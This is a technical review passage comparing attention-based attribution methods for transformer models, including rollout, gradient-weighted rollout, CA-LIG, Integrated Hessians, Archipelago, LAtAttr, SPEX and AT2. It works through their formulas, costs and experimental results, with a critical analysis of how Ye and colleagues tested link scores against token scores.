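They tested both on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores for the classification token, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

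| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the upper layers, rollout and flow clearly beat raw attention. But raw attention in layer 1, where each position still holds its own word, did almost as well as rollout over the whole model. This fits the view that mixing makes the upper maps hard to read. It also means the improvement looks large partly because the usual comparison is with the last layer. The advantage nearly disappeared on a version of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, that was trained to classify sentiment. In its last layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

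Sarpong and Commey write that rollout has become one of the two standard attribution methods for transformers, though *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes it as "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified". Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn about its simplifying assumptions. They add that the mask biases rollout toward early tokens in models that generate text, because every later position can attend to them.

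Indirect routes can make up much of the combined map. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applies rollout to a model that estimates pulse from face video and keeps only the strongest links in each layer. Rollout restored many of the excluded connections through intermediate positions, and these made up about 48 percent of the total weight between different positions. The paper treats this as leakage because it moved weight from skin to background. But faithfulness scores stayed about the same, and multiplying the layer maps should include routes through intermediate positions. The problem is that rollout doesn't show whether any useful content traveled along them.

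### Multiplying link scores

Rollout gives the same map for every class and doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) criticize both limitations in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. In each layer, they multiply the gradient for each attention weight by a relevance score from LRP, set negative results to zero, average over heads, and add the identity matrix. They then multiply the layers' matrices together.

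A simpler version appears in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It replaces the relevance score with the attention weight itself:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

Here ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and the average is over heads. R starts as the identity and each layer updates it, so the final R is the product of the factors I + Ā, with the top layer on the left. For a classifier, the row of R for the classification token gives a score for each input token. The entries of ∇A ⊙ A are the one-step link scores from earlier, so the method is a rollout of link scores. LAtAttr scores could replace them with no other changes.

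Multiplying link scores is harder to justify than multiplying attention weights. Cui and Fan point out that a gradient-weighted entry is a contribution measured in the output's units, no longer a proportion that can be applied repeatedly. Suppose a probability rises by 0.4 only because content from C reaches A through B. Cutting either link would remove the whole effect, so layer-wise scaling gives each link a score of 0.4. Multiplying the two scores the route at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, although the route is responsible for all 0.4.

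Multiplying a link score from layer 1 by one from layer 2 wrongly counts the later layers twice, because the layer 1 score already includes everything that later layers do with the content. The result also depends on the units. Expressing the output in percent rather than as a fraction multiplies each link score by 100 and the score of a two-link route by 10,000, which can change the ranking of direct and indirect routes.

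In practice, the entries are usually far below 1, as Cui and Fan also note. An image model with 197 tokens has 197 × 197 links per head, and they share a limited total. Two links that score 0.01 each give a route of only 0.0001. Nearly everything in the product then comes from single links:

$$(I + \bar A_L)\cdots(I + \bar A_1) \approx I + \bar A_1 + \dots + \bar A_L$$

The right-hand side is the identity plus a sum over layers. So when the scores are this small, gradient-weighted rollout is close to the simple sum with negative scores removed, and it does little to trace indirect routes. This could change for very long texts or models with very many layers, because the number of routes grows quickly.

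*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. Its method, IIA, combines gradient-weighted rollout with integration. In an image transformer, IIA independently scales the input image and the last layer's attention from zero to their actual values. For each combination of scales, it computes a rollout in which every attention matrix is multiplied by its gradient, then averages the results. A version with three integrals also scales the attention in the second-to-last layer. With 10 steps per integral, the two versions evaluate 100 and 1,000 combinations. IIA performed comparably when a sum replaced the matrix product in the rollout.

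IIA scales the attention each layer computes from the vectors it receives, so scaling the second-to-last layer never overwrites the last layer's response. This resembles the alternative to joint scaling described earlier, except that IIA uses a separate multiplier for each layer. Because IIA integrates a whole rollout instead of a plain gradient, its map is not guaranteed to add up to the change in the output.

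The next table compares these methods on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, using images from the ImageNet validation set. The tests mask an image's pixels step by step and measure the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first and slowly when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first.

| Method | Highest-scoring pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-scoring pixels first (higher is better) |
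|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Chefer et al. 2020, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Chefer et al. 2020, all layers multiplied | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Chefer et al. 2021 | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| IIA, two integrals | 15.19 | 56.01 |
| IIA, three integrals | 14.96 | 57.68 |

The product over layers improved the 2020 method by only one or two points. Chefer and colleagues likewise attribute most of their method's advantage to combining relevance with gradients. Integration helped somewhat more. Some of that gain comes from scaling the image. But in a separate comparison, scaling only the last layer's attention did better than scaling only the image, and scaling both did best.

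These tests score image regions, so they provide little evidence about whether an entry for a pair of tokens is correct. They also average results over many images, so errors on particular routes would be hard to see.

### CA-LIG

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, take a different approach, applying IG to tokens in every layer and using attention only to connect them. Their method is called Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, or CA-LIG. Despite its name, it does not compute link scores in the sense of LAtAttr. It works as follows:

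1. In each layer, apply IG to the vectors at all positions, moving from a baseline to their actual values in 50 steps. Adding up the components of each vector's score gives one signed relevance score per position.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight, at the actual attention.
3. Normalize the relevance scores and multiply each link's gradient by the score of a token at one end of it, presumably the token that the link draws on.
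4. Average over heads, add the identity, rescale the rows, and multiply the layers together.
5. Split the final matrix into positive entries, which support the class, and negative entries, which oppose it.

The formula also has a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that controls how much the attention gradients count relative to the token scores alone. Mersha and Kalita set λ to 1 in all experiments and describe this as a balance, but in their formula a value of 1 removes the separate token term.

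The tests cover BERT on film reviews and newsgroup posts, two multilingual models on Amharic hate speech, and an image transformer. On film reviews where people had marked the words that justify the label, CA-LIG's top-ranked words overlapped with the marked words more than any baseline's did, at every cutoff from 5 to 50 percent of the text. This overlap measures agreement with human readers and doesn't show whether the scores reflect how the model reached its prediction.

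The image test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It adds the most important patches to a blurred image, or deletes them from the original, and measures the area under the model's confidence curve.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG on the input | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Chefer et al. 2020 | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

CA-LIG did best on both measures, but it beat the 2020 method by much less than it beat ordinary IG. Mersha and Kalita did not compare it with AttAttr or LAtAttr, and they acknowledge that the image tests are limited. They also traced one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", through BERT, though a single example can't establish a general pattern. Relevance was low in layers 1 to 4, rose to a local peak in layer 8 and was highest in layer 12, mostly on "absolutely" and "amazing".

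Building the final map this way causes two problems. Step 3 uses only the gradient of the attention weight, not the weight itself, so a link with a weight near zero can get a high score if the output would respond strongly to an increase. AttAttr and LAtAttr would score that link near zero. Keeping the signs also means that, in the product, a route through two links that both oppose the class counts as support for it.

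The printed formula also multiplies the layers in the wrong order. It places block 1 on the left, although Mersha and Kalita number their blocks from the input. In the example with A, B and C, this order loses the route from C to A. The formula looks the same as the one in Chefer and colleagues, but they number their blocks from the output, so their order is correct. The code may still multiply the layers in the right order.

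Running IG in every layer takes about as much computation as LAtAttr with the same number of steps. For a 12-layer model, 50 steps per layer require 600 forward and backward passes per text. Mersha and Kalita recommend the method mainly for offline analysis, and they have not tested it on models that generate text.

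## What a pair score can say that a token score cannot

Adding up link scores to get one score per token discards the information about pairs. Some outputs depend on two tokens together, and the token scores for a single text cannot show this.

The product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 illustrate the problem when both inputs equal 1 and the reference point is 0. On the straight path both inputs equal α, so the product's gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α, which averages 1/2. The average's gradient is 1/2 everywhere. IG therefore gives each input 1/2 in both cases.

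| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Output when both inputs are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output when only one input is 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output when both inputs are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG score of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one input reduces the product to zero but only halves the average. The product's inputs interact, meaning their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

A better token method would not help, because any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs alike must give each input 1/2. In both functions, the two inputs are interchangeable and the output rises by 1. One such method is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that the Shapley value always divides an interaction equally among the inputs involved.

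Running a token method again on an altered input helps distinguish the product from the average. With x₂ set to 0, the score of x₁ is 0 for the product but still 1/2 for the average. Methods that directly measure interactions build on such comparisons.

### Questions about two things

Ye and colleagues wanted pair scores because reading comprehension often requires comparisons. They studied yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually draw on more than one passage. Most of these yes/no questions ask whether A and B are both something, or whether they share a property such as nationality. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 when the corresponding film is a documentary and 0 otherwise, the correct answer to "Are both documentaries?" behaves like the product x₁x₂. A model that only counted mentions of "documentary" would behave more like the average of x₁ and x₂.

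In one example, a model correctly answered yes to a question of this kind, and it still answered yes when Ye and colleagues changed either or both occurrences of "documentary" in the passage to "romance". IG gave both occurrences high scores, as did DiffMask, a method that learns which tokens one can hide without changing the answer. Those scores would lead a reader to think the model had compared the two films. LAtAttr gave most of the credit to links with the question and little to links with "documentary", which fits the model's behavior better.

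The answer in the example did not depend on either word, so a token method could have described the model correctly by giving both words low scores. The example therefore counts against those particular token scores, but it does not show the limitation that the two functions illustrate. Token scores are inherently inadequate only when the words matter and one needs to know whether they matter jointly.

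Questions about sameness or difference are even harder for token scores. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 when both are on or both are off. Along the path from the reference point, where both are off, to the point where both are on, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − 2α, which averages 0. Both inputs therefore score 0, even though changing either one would flip the output. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, show the same failure in a neural network, where IG gives the same scores whether both features are on or both are off.

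The problem also affects models that rate the similarity of two texts. These models compare the texts by multiplying their embeddings, so a word's effect always depends on the other text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) concludes that scores for individual features are not sufficient for such models.

### A link is not an interaction

Each link score belongs to two positions, so it can be read as a measure of interaction. Hao and colleagues write that larger scores indicate "more interaction" between two tokens, and Ye and colleagues classify both AttAttr and LAtAttr as interaction methods. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for inspecting language models that adds up link scores over heads and displays the totals as interaction scores.

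A link score measures how much the output gained from position i drawing on position j. Two tokens interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the other. A pair can have a high link score without interacting, or the reverse.

A classifier might compute its output from the classification token, which attends to two words with weights a₁ = a₂ = 0.5. Let the output be a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. If x₁ = x₂ = 1, the gradient with respect to each weight is 1, so each link scores 0.5. The tokens don't interact, though, because each word adds 0.5 whether or not the other is present, and the content of the classification token has no effect.

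Now suppose an MLP block at the classification token turns the sum u = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ into max(0, 2u − 1). With both words present, u is 1 and the output is 1. With only one, u is 0.5 and the output is 0, so the words interact just as they do in the product. To compute the link scores, one scales both weights by α, so u = α. The gradient for each weight is 0 until α reaches 0.5 and 2 after that, so it averages 1, and each link again scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

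| | Without the MLP block | With the MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one word | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score of the link from the classification token to each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of any link between the two words | 0 | 0 |
| Do the words interact? | No | Yes |

Link scores therefore do not distinguish these two models, just as token scores did not distinguish the average from the product. Pooling does not help, because the pooled score that Ye and colleagues use is 1 for the two words in both models.

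Something like the second model seems to occur in practice. *All for One* (2025) examines how language models do arithmetic without writing out intermediate steps. The experiments suppressed input-specific computation in the early layers, let information from other tokens reach the last token in only a few middle layers, and confined all later computation to the last token. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of problems. The numbers in a sum interact, because the correct answer depends on all of them, but the model apparently doesn't need links between them.

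Links are somewhat related to interactions. An attention weight can depend on the tokens at both ends, and tokens compete for weight, so few pairs in a real transformer will have an interaction of exactly zero. But a link score would be the same if the weight were a constant that did not depend on either token. Li and colleagues found that the important heads in a translation model focused either on nearby tokens or on tokens with related meanings. A high link score is probably better evidence of an interaction in a head that matches meanings than in one that always attends to the previous token.

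Li and colleagues also examined a question about what people who tend to postpone work must do to finish on time. Their GPT-2 model wrongly preferred "antedate" to "hasten", and "postpone" had a high summed link score with "antedate" and a low one with "hasten". They suggest the model was matching related words, which is plausible, but the scores show only that the model's output was sensitive to the links between "postpone" and "antedate". One could test for an interaction by replacing "postpone" with an unrelated verb and checking whether the preference for "antedate" disappears.

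What link scores do add is a route. They can show that a word affected the answer because the question drew on it in layer 3, for example, which neither a token score nor an interaction score can show. (In upper layers the route is less certain, since each position holds a mixture of tokens.)

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues measure interactions by applying IG to itself. The IG score of input i, written φ_i(x), is a function of all the inputs, so one can ask how much input j contributed to it. For two different inputs, the answer is

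$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how fast the gradient for x_i changes as x_j changes, and it is zero wherever the two inputs contribute separately. The variable α marks the position on the path for the original IG score, and β marks the position on the path for the second application of IG. The chain rule produces the factor α. The factor β appears because the change in x_i is smaller when the inner path ends partway to the actual input.

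A similar formula with an additional first-derivative term gives Γ_ii, the main effect of input i, which equals its IG score minus its interactions with all other inputs. The method is called Integrated Hessians because the matrix of all second derivatives is called the Hessian. Its scores are symmetric (Γ_ij = Γ_ji), and all entries sum to f(x) − f(x′).

For the product, the second derivative is 1 everywhere and αβ averages 1/4, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both 1/4. The main effects are also 1/4 each. For the average, the second derivative is 0, so only the main effects remain, at 1/2 each.

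| | Product | Average | Exactly one input on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG score of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Main effect of each input | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁ | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of all entries | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians distinguishes the three functions. The last column also shows why IG gives misleading zeros. Each input would raise the output on its own, but a negative interaction between them cancels both effects.

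Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to the first column because it gives half of the total to main effects, even though neither input of the product has any effect without the other. Their modified version assigns the effects of single inputs and pairs directly, by comparing outputs with each input present or absent, and uses Integrated Hessians only for larger groups. This gives the interaction in the product a score of 1 and the main effects a score of 0.

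Interactions among more than two inputs remain a problem for any pair score. The Integrated Hessians formulas divide the product x₁x₂x₃ into 2/9 for each of the three pairs and 1/9 for each input. A reader can't tell from these numbers that the output needs all three inputs at once. Comparison questions probably often involve such three-way interactions, because the question determines which property of the two things matters.

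The method also requires second derivatives, a condition that Sarpong and Commey list among its assumptions. The function max(0, 2u − 1) from the MLP example consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero except at the corner, where it does not exist, and a program would find no interaction. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing such functions with softplus, a smooth curve that stays close to the two pieces, without retraining the model. As the curve gets sharper, the interaction in the example approaches 0.35. The product has an interaction of 1/2, although the two functions agree whenever each input is 0 or 1, because the method also depends on how the functions behave between those values. BERT needs no replacement, since its MLP blocks already use a smooth function.

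Janizek and colleagues used interaction scores to compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, while a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" was negative by itself. The simpler network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This suggests that only DistilBERT had learned how negation works, though a single sentence can't establish that.

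The main obstacle is the computation and memory required. A text of 128 tokens enters BERT-base as 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, so its Hessian has about 9.7 billion entries and takes about 39 gigabytes at four bytes each. The calculation needs a Hessian at every point on the path, and Janizek and colleagues typically needed between 50 and 300 points. Li and colleagues found that this required too much memory for larger models, so they used link scores instead.

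Computing the Hessian's product with one token's change at a time avoids storing the full Hessian. Each product gives that token's interactions with all the others. But 128 tokens and 50 points would still require 6,400 products, and each takes more computation than an ordinary gradient.

The same approach could detect the interaction in the MLP example from the attention weights by taking second derivatives for pairs of links. But a single layer of BERT-base has 196,608 links on a text of 128 tokens, and so about 19 billion pairs. The method would only be practical for a few links chosen in advance.

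More recent work also attributes attributions, but with other methods. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does this with AttnLRP in the language model Gemma 3. For a request about a vegan recipe, "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" had the highest token scores, while the pair scores highlighted "honey" with "butter". *H-Sets* (2026) uses Hessians to find larger sets of interacting features in image classifiers.

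### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a method that needs no derivatives. It runs the model on texts in which a neutral symbol replaces some of the tokens. Its ArchDetect part looks for interactions, and its ArchAttribute part scores sets of tokens.

ArchDetect compares four outputs for each pair of tokens:

$$\delta_{ij} = f(\text{both}) - f(i \text{ only}) - f(j \text{ only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

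If the two tokens contribute separately, δ is zero. For the product, δ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the average, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. For the MLP example, δ is also 1, without smoothing. ArchDetect computes δ once with all other tokens in place and once with all of them masked, then averages the two squared values. Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures the strength of an interaction but not whether it raised or lowered the output.

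The method then merges overlapping pairs. If A interacts with B and B with C, all three form one set. ArchAttribute scores each set I by keeping only its tokens and masking the rest:

$$\phi(I) = f(x_I + x'_{\setminus I}) - f(x')$$

Here x_I contains the actual tokens in the set, x′_{∖I} contains the masked tokens outside it, and x′ is the fully masked text. If the sets don't overlap and include every interaction, their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

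The interaction δ and the set score φ measure different things. Suppose that "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 3 when alone, but by only 4 together. The interaction δ is then positive, −4 + 3 + 3 − 0 = 2, because the second word adds little to the first. The set score φ is −4. Tsang and colleagues argue that only a negative score makes sense to a reader, and they criticize Integrated Hessians for using the interaction as the explanation. Their objection is fair if the goal is to find what a phrase contributes. However, φ alone does not show whether the words interact. For x₁ and x₂ together, φ is 1 for both the product and the average, although the variables interact only in the product.

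Ye and colleagues object that masking all but two words of a passage, and the question with it, leaves a meaningless input with nothing to answer, so the model's output reveals little about how it handles real questions. This is a serious problem for ArchAttribute and for the half of ArchDetect that masks the surrounding text, but much less serious for the other half, which masks at most two tokens at a time.

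Replacing words with realistic alternatives would avoid most of the problem. The four versions of the documentary question, with "documentary" or "romance" in each place, are the four texts needed to compute δ. Ye and colleagues instead recorded only whether the model's answer ever changed, and counted any change as a sign that the model compares the two properties. A model that checked only the first film would pass this test without comparing anything, but its δ would be 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

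The size of an interaction also depends on the choice of output. If two words each add 2 to a raw class score that starts at 0, they don't interact in that score. Converting the score to a probability with the logistic function gives 0.98 with both words, 0.88 with either one and 0.5 with neither, so δ is −0.28. This interaction comes entirely from the saturation of the logistic function. Whether or not this is why Tsang and colleagues use the raw score, it is the better choice for finding words that the model combines.

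ArchDetect needs many runs because the number of pairs grows with the square of the text length. A text of 128 tokens has 8,128 pairs, and measuring each pair in both contexts takes about 16,500 forward passes. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes Archipelago as faster than the other interaction methods it reviews, while Janizek and colleagues argue that methods that test every pair separately scale worse than theirs. For a text of this length, ArchDetect and their method probably need the same order of magnitude of compute.

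The table compares the methods, with costs for BERT-base on 128 tokens.

| Method | What it scores | Direction | Completeness | Cost | What a high positive score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG on tokens | One token | None | Over all tokens | 20 to 300 passes | The token raised the output, alone or with others |
| Link scores (LAtAttr) | One attention link | From j to i | Within each layer | 240 passes with 20 steps | Content that i drew from j raised the output |
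| Integrated Hessians | A pair of tokens | None | Over all pairs and main effects | About 6,400 second-derivative calculations with 50 points | The tokens raised the output more together than separately |
| Archipelago: ArchDetect | A pair of tokens | None | No | About 16,500 forward passes | The effect of one token depends on the other |
| Archipelago: ArchAttribute | A set of tokens | None | Over separate sets that include every interaction | One forward pass per set, plus one for the masked text | The set raises the output when everything else is masked |

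## Tests of link scores against token scores

In 2021, Ye and colleagues ran the main experiment comparing link scores with token scores. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, to answer questions about passages, then applied LAtAttr, AttAttr and five other methods to it.

### Predicting how a model reacts to changes

If an explanation gives a word a high score, a reader will expect the model's answer to depend on that word. Ye and colleagues tested this expectation by altering the text of examples in realistic ways and recording whether the model's answer changed. They then tried to predict each outcome using only the explanation of the original text. Simulation accuracy is the share of examples they predicted correctly.

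For the question from earlier about whether two films are both documentaries, the test works as follows:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, in this case that it compares the genres of the two films.
2. Write a passage for every combination of "documentary" and "romance", which gives the original and three altered versions.
3. Run the model on all four. It answered yes each time, so the hypothesis is false for this example.
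4. Add up the scores that a method gave to the two occurrences of "documentary" in the original passage.
5. Predict that the answer will change if the sum is above a threshold.

IG and DiffMask therefore point to the wrong prediction by scoring the two words high, while LAtAttr points to the right one by scoring them low.

The full experiment had three settings.

| Setting | Alteration | Original examples | Texts in total | Score used for the prediction |
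|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA yes/no questions | Swap the property words in the passage | 50 | 200 | Sum for the property words |
| HotpotQA bridge questions | Add a misleading sentence | 50 | 150 | Share of the question's total that goes to its main part |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Add a misleading sentence | 276 | 1,506 | Sum for the names and numbers in the question |

One yes/no question is whether the astronauts Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany, and the alterations swap "German" and "French" in the passage. Ye and colleagues looked through 61 questions to find 50 whose passages stated the property explicitly. The model's answer changed for 52 percent of these and stayed the same under every alteration for the other 48 percent.

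A bridge question requires an intermediate fact. One asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel "was voted to be" in 1992, so the model must first identify the father. Two of the researchers each wrote a sentence that answers only the main part of the question, such as one about a vote for Robert Lewandowski. A model that ignores the part about the father may then pick the wrong person. These sentences changed the model's answer to 56 percent of the questions.

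SQuAD is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and its adversarial version adds sentences to the passages that resemble the question but do not answer it. Ye and colleagues kept only examples with at least four such sentences. They expected that a model relying on the names and numbers in a question would not be misled by any of the added sentences.

### Results on RoBERTa

The next table gives each method's simulation accuracy, then the AUC of its scores, both in percent. Guessing gives an AUC of 50. LIME and SHAP are token methods that fit a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. The majority baseline always predicts the more common outcome, and the confidence baseline uses only the model's confidence in its original answer.

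| Method | Scores | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Nothing | 52.0 / – | 56.0 / – | 52.1 / – |
| Confidence | Whole answer | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| LIME | Tokens | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
| SHAP | Tokens | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| IG | Tokens | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| DiffMask | Tokens | 66.0 / 60.2 | 68.0 / 62.3 | 57.6 / 53.6 |
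| Archipelago | Pairs | 56.0 / 53.2 | 62.0 / 57.5 | 58.6 / 56.2 |
| AttAttr | Pairs | 66.0 / 63.6 | 72.0 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 72.5 |
| LAtAttr | Pairs | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

LAtAttr had the highest accuracy in all three settings. The best token methods reached 72, 76 and 67.7 percent, so LAtAttr led by 12 points on yes/no questions and about 2 points in the other two settings. On yes/no questions it was significantly better than every other method. Its lead was not significant over SHAP, IG or AttAttr on bridge questions, or over AttAttr on SQuAD.

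In the tests by Ye and colleagues, one pair method did better than the token methods, but clearly so only on yes/no questions. Their conclusion that pair scores suit reading comprehension better than token scores is broader than these results support. Scoring pairs is not enough by itself, since AttAttr and Archipelago both score pairs and both did worse than IG on yes/no questions. In both HotpotQA settings, the three pair methods had a lower average accuracy than the four token methods.

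Comparing LAtAttr with AttAttr is a better test of layer-wise scaling, since the two methods differ only in how they scale attention. LAtAttr, the layer-wise version, was more accurate by 18 points on yes/no questions, 6 on bridge questions and 0.6 on SQuAD, where its AUC was slightly lower. This is good evidence that layer-wise scaling can help a lot, but Ye and colleagues do not explain why most of the benefit came on yes/no questions.

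### Thresholds and small samples

With 50 examples, each one accounts for 2 percentage points. LAtAttr beat the best token method by six examples on yes/no questions and by one on bridge questions. Its accuracy of 84 percent has a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 71 to 92 percent.

The accuracies are also somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same examples they used to measure it. If a method scored the 50 yes/no examples at random, a threshold chosen in advance would give about 50 percent accuracy, but the best threshold would give about 58 percent on average, and at least 64 percent about one time in seven. This seems to have happened with the confidence baseline. Its accuracy on yes/no questions was 64 percent, but its AUC was 49.8, no better than guessing.

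This problem affects every method, so it does not explain LAtAttr's lead. A random score would almost never reach 84 percent, and the gap is similar in AUC, which needs no threshold (87.9 for LAtAttr against 75.2 for IG). But the absolute accuracies do not measure how well LAtAttr would predict the model's behavior on new questions. That would require setting the threshold on one group of examples and measuring accuracy on another.

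### Does the test use the pairs?

The test uses the pooled score described earlier, which adds up every link that involves the chosen words. The sum doesn't show which words the links connect. If the only strong link scores 0.4, the sum is 0.4 whether that link runs from one "documentary" to the other or from "documentary" to a comma, although only the first link suggests a comparison.

The sum is nearly a token score, because adding up separate scores for the chosen words would give the same total except for links between two of those words. The experiment therefore compares ways of measuring the importance of a group of words. Ye and colleagues suggest that token methods did worse on yes/no questions because interactions between tokens matter there, but LAtAttr's advantage in this test can't come from information about which tokens interacted with each other.

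The accuracy of the yes/no test could come partly from the overall size of the scores. The test uses the raw sum for the property words, and when attention has a large total effect on the answer, the sums for all words in the example tend to be larger. Using the total of all link scores as the predictor would show how much this contributes. The bridge test is less affected because it divides by the total for the question.

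Knowing which tokens were linked helped people read the maps. In one bridge question, the strongest link connected "what government position" in the question to "United States Ambassador" in the passage. This suggests that the model ignored the rest of the question, which described the person. Consistent with this, adding a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state changed the model's answer. To test systematically whether knowing the pairs helps, one could add up only the links between the property words and the question, or between the two property words, and check whether these sums predict better than the full sum.

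The choice of words and the rule for combining their scores also affect the results. DiffMask did poorly partly because it is designed to find the tokens a model needs and gives many of them high scores, so a sum gives little information about any one word. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a different rule might improve its results.

Finally, when Ye and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs, the model often gave a different answer. They suspect that it had learned to expect the answer in certain places, such as the first paragraph. None of the explanations could reveal this, because a score for a word or a link does not separate the effect of its content from the effect of its position.

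### Evidence from newer language models

No one appears to have published a test of LAtAttr on a modern generative language model. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) mentions AttAttr as a way to trace what a model draws from its input at each layer, but uses AttnLRP, which can score the internal vectors in every layer and suits transformers well. *LIG*, a 2026 method that applies IG between pairs of tokens, still uses BERT-base. It also measures how much one token's vector changes another's within a layer, rather than how much a link affects the prediction.

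*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that interactions matter in newer models. It runs a model on many versions of a text with different parts masked, then fits a formula with terms for single parts and for groups of parts. Testing every group would take far too many runs, so the method assumes that only a few groups matter and chooses masks that make those groups easy to find.

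They tested SPEX on HotpotQA with Llama-3.2-3B, treating each sentence as one part, and measured how well each formula predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs across their three datasets, SPEX was up to 20 percent more accurate than methods that score each part separately, such as LIME and SHAP. This result supports the view that single scores miss something important when a question draws on several facts. The experiments did not test whether attention links capture what single scores miss.

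With its published settings, SPEX would need roughly 23,000 runs of the model for a text of 64 sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a later version, ProxySPEX, is about as faithful with a tenth of the runs. The paper also questions one of the checks on HotpotQA, which compared the groups that SPEX found with supporting facts marked by people. These people listed the facts without indicating how they combine, so the check has the same weakness as adding up all the links of a word.

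### AT2: learning which heads to use

Attention weights may be more useful than the early criticism suggested if one knows which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, present a method called AT2 that learns one coefficient for each head. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

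Here Attn_ℓh(s) is the attention from head h in layer ℓ to the source while the model generates its answer, summed over the tokens in the source and averaged over the tokens in the answer. The coefficient θ_ℓh is the same for every text. A link score also multiplies an attention weight by a measure of its effect, but that measure comes from gradients on the text being scored. AT2 can therefore show that a head is usually informative, but not that its attention mattered in a particular case.

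To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and removed a random half of the sources from each, 32 times per example. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how these removals changed the probability of the model's answer. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. On a model with 32 layers, LAtAttr with 20 steps would need 640 forward and backward passes for each text, so AT2 would need less total compute after at most 100 texts. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

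"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets, and on a small DeepSeek reasoning model with two more, using 400 examples from each dataset. One measure was how much the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and a gradient method, and about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each text. Average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, which suggests that the learned coefficients matter.

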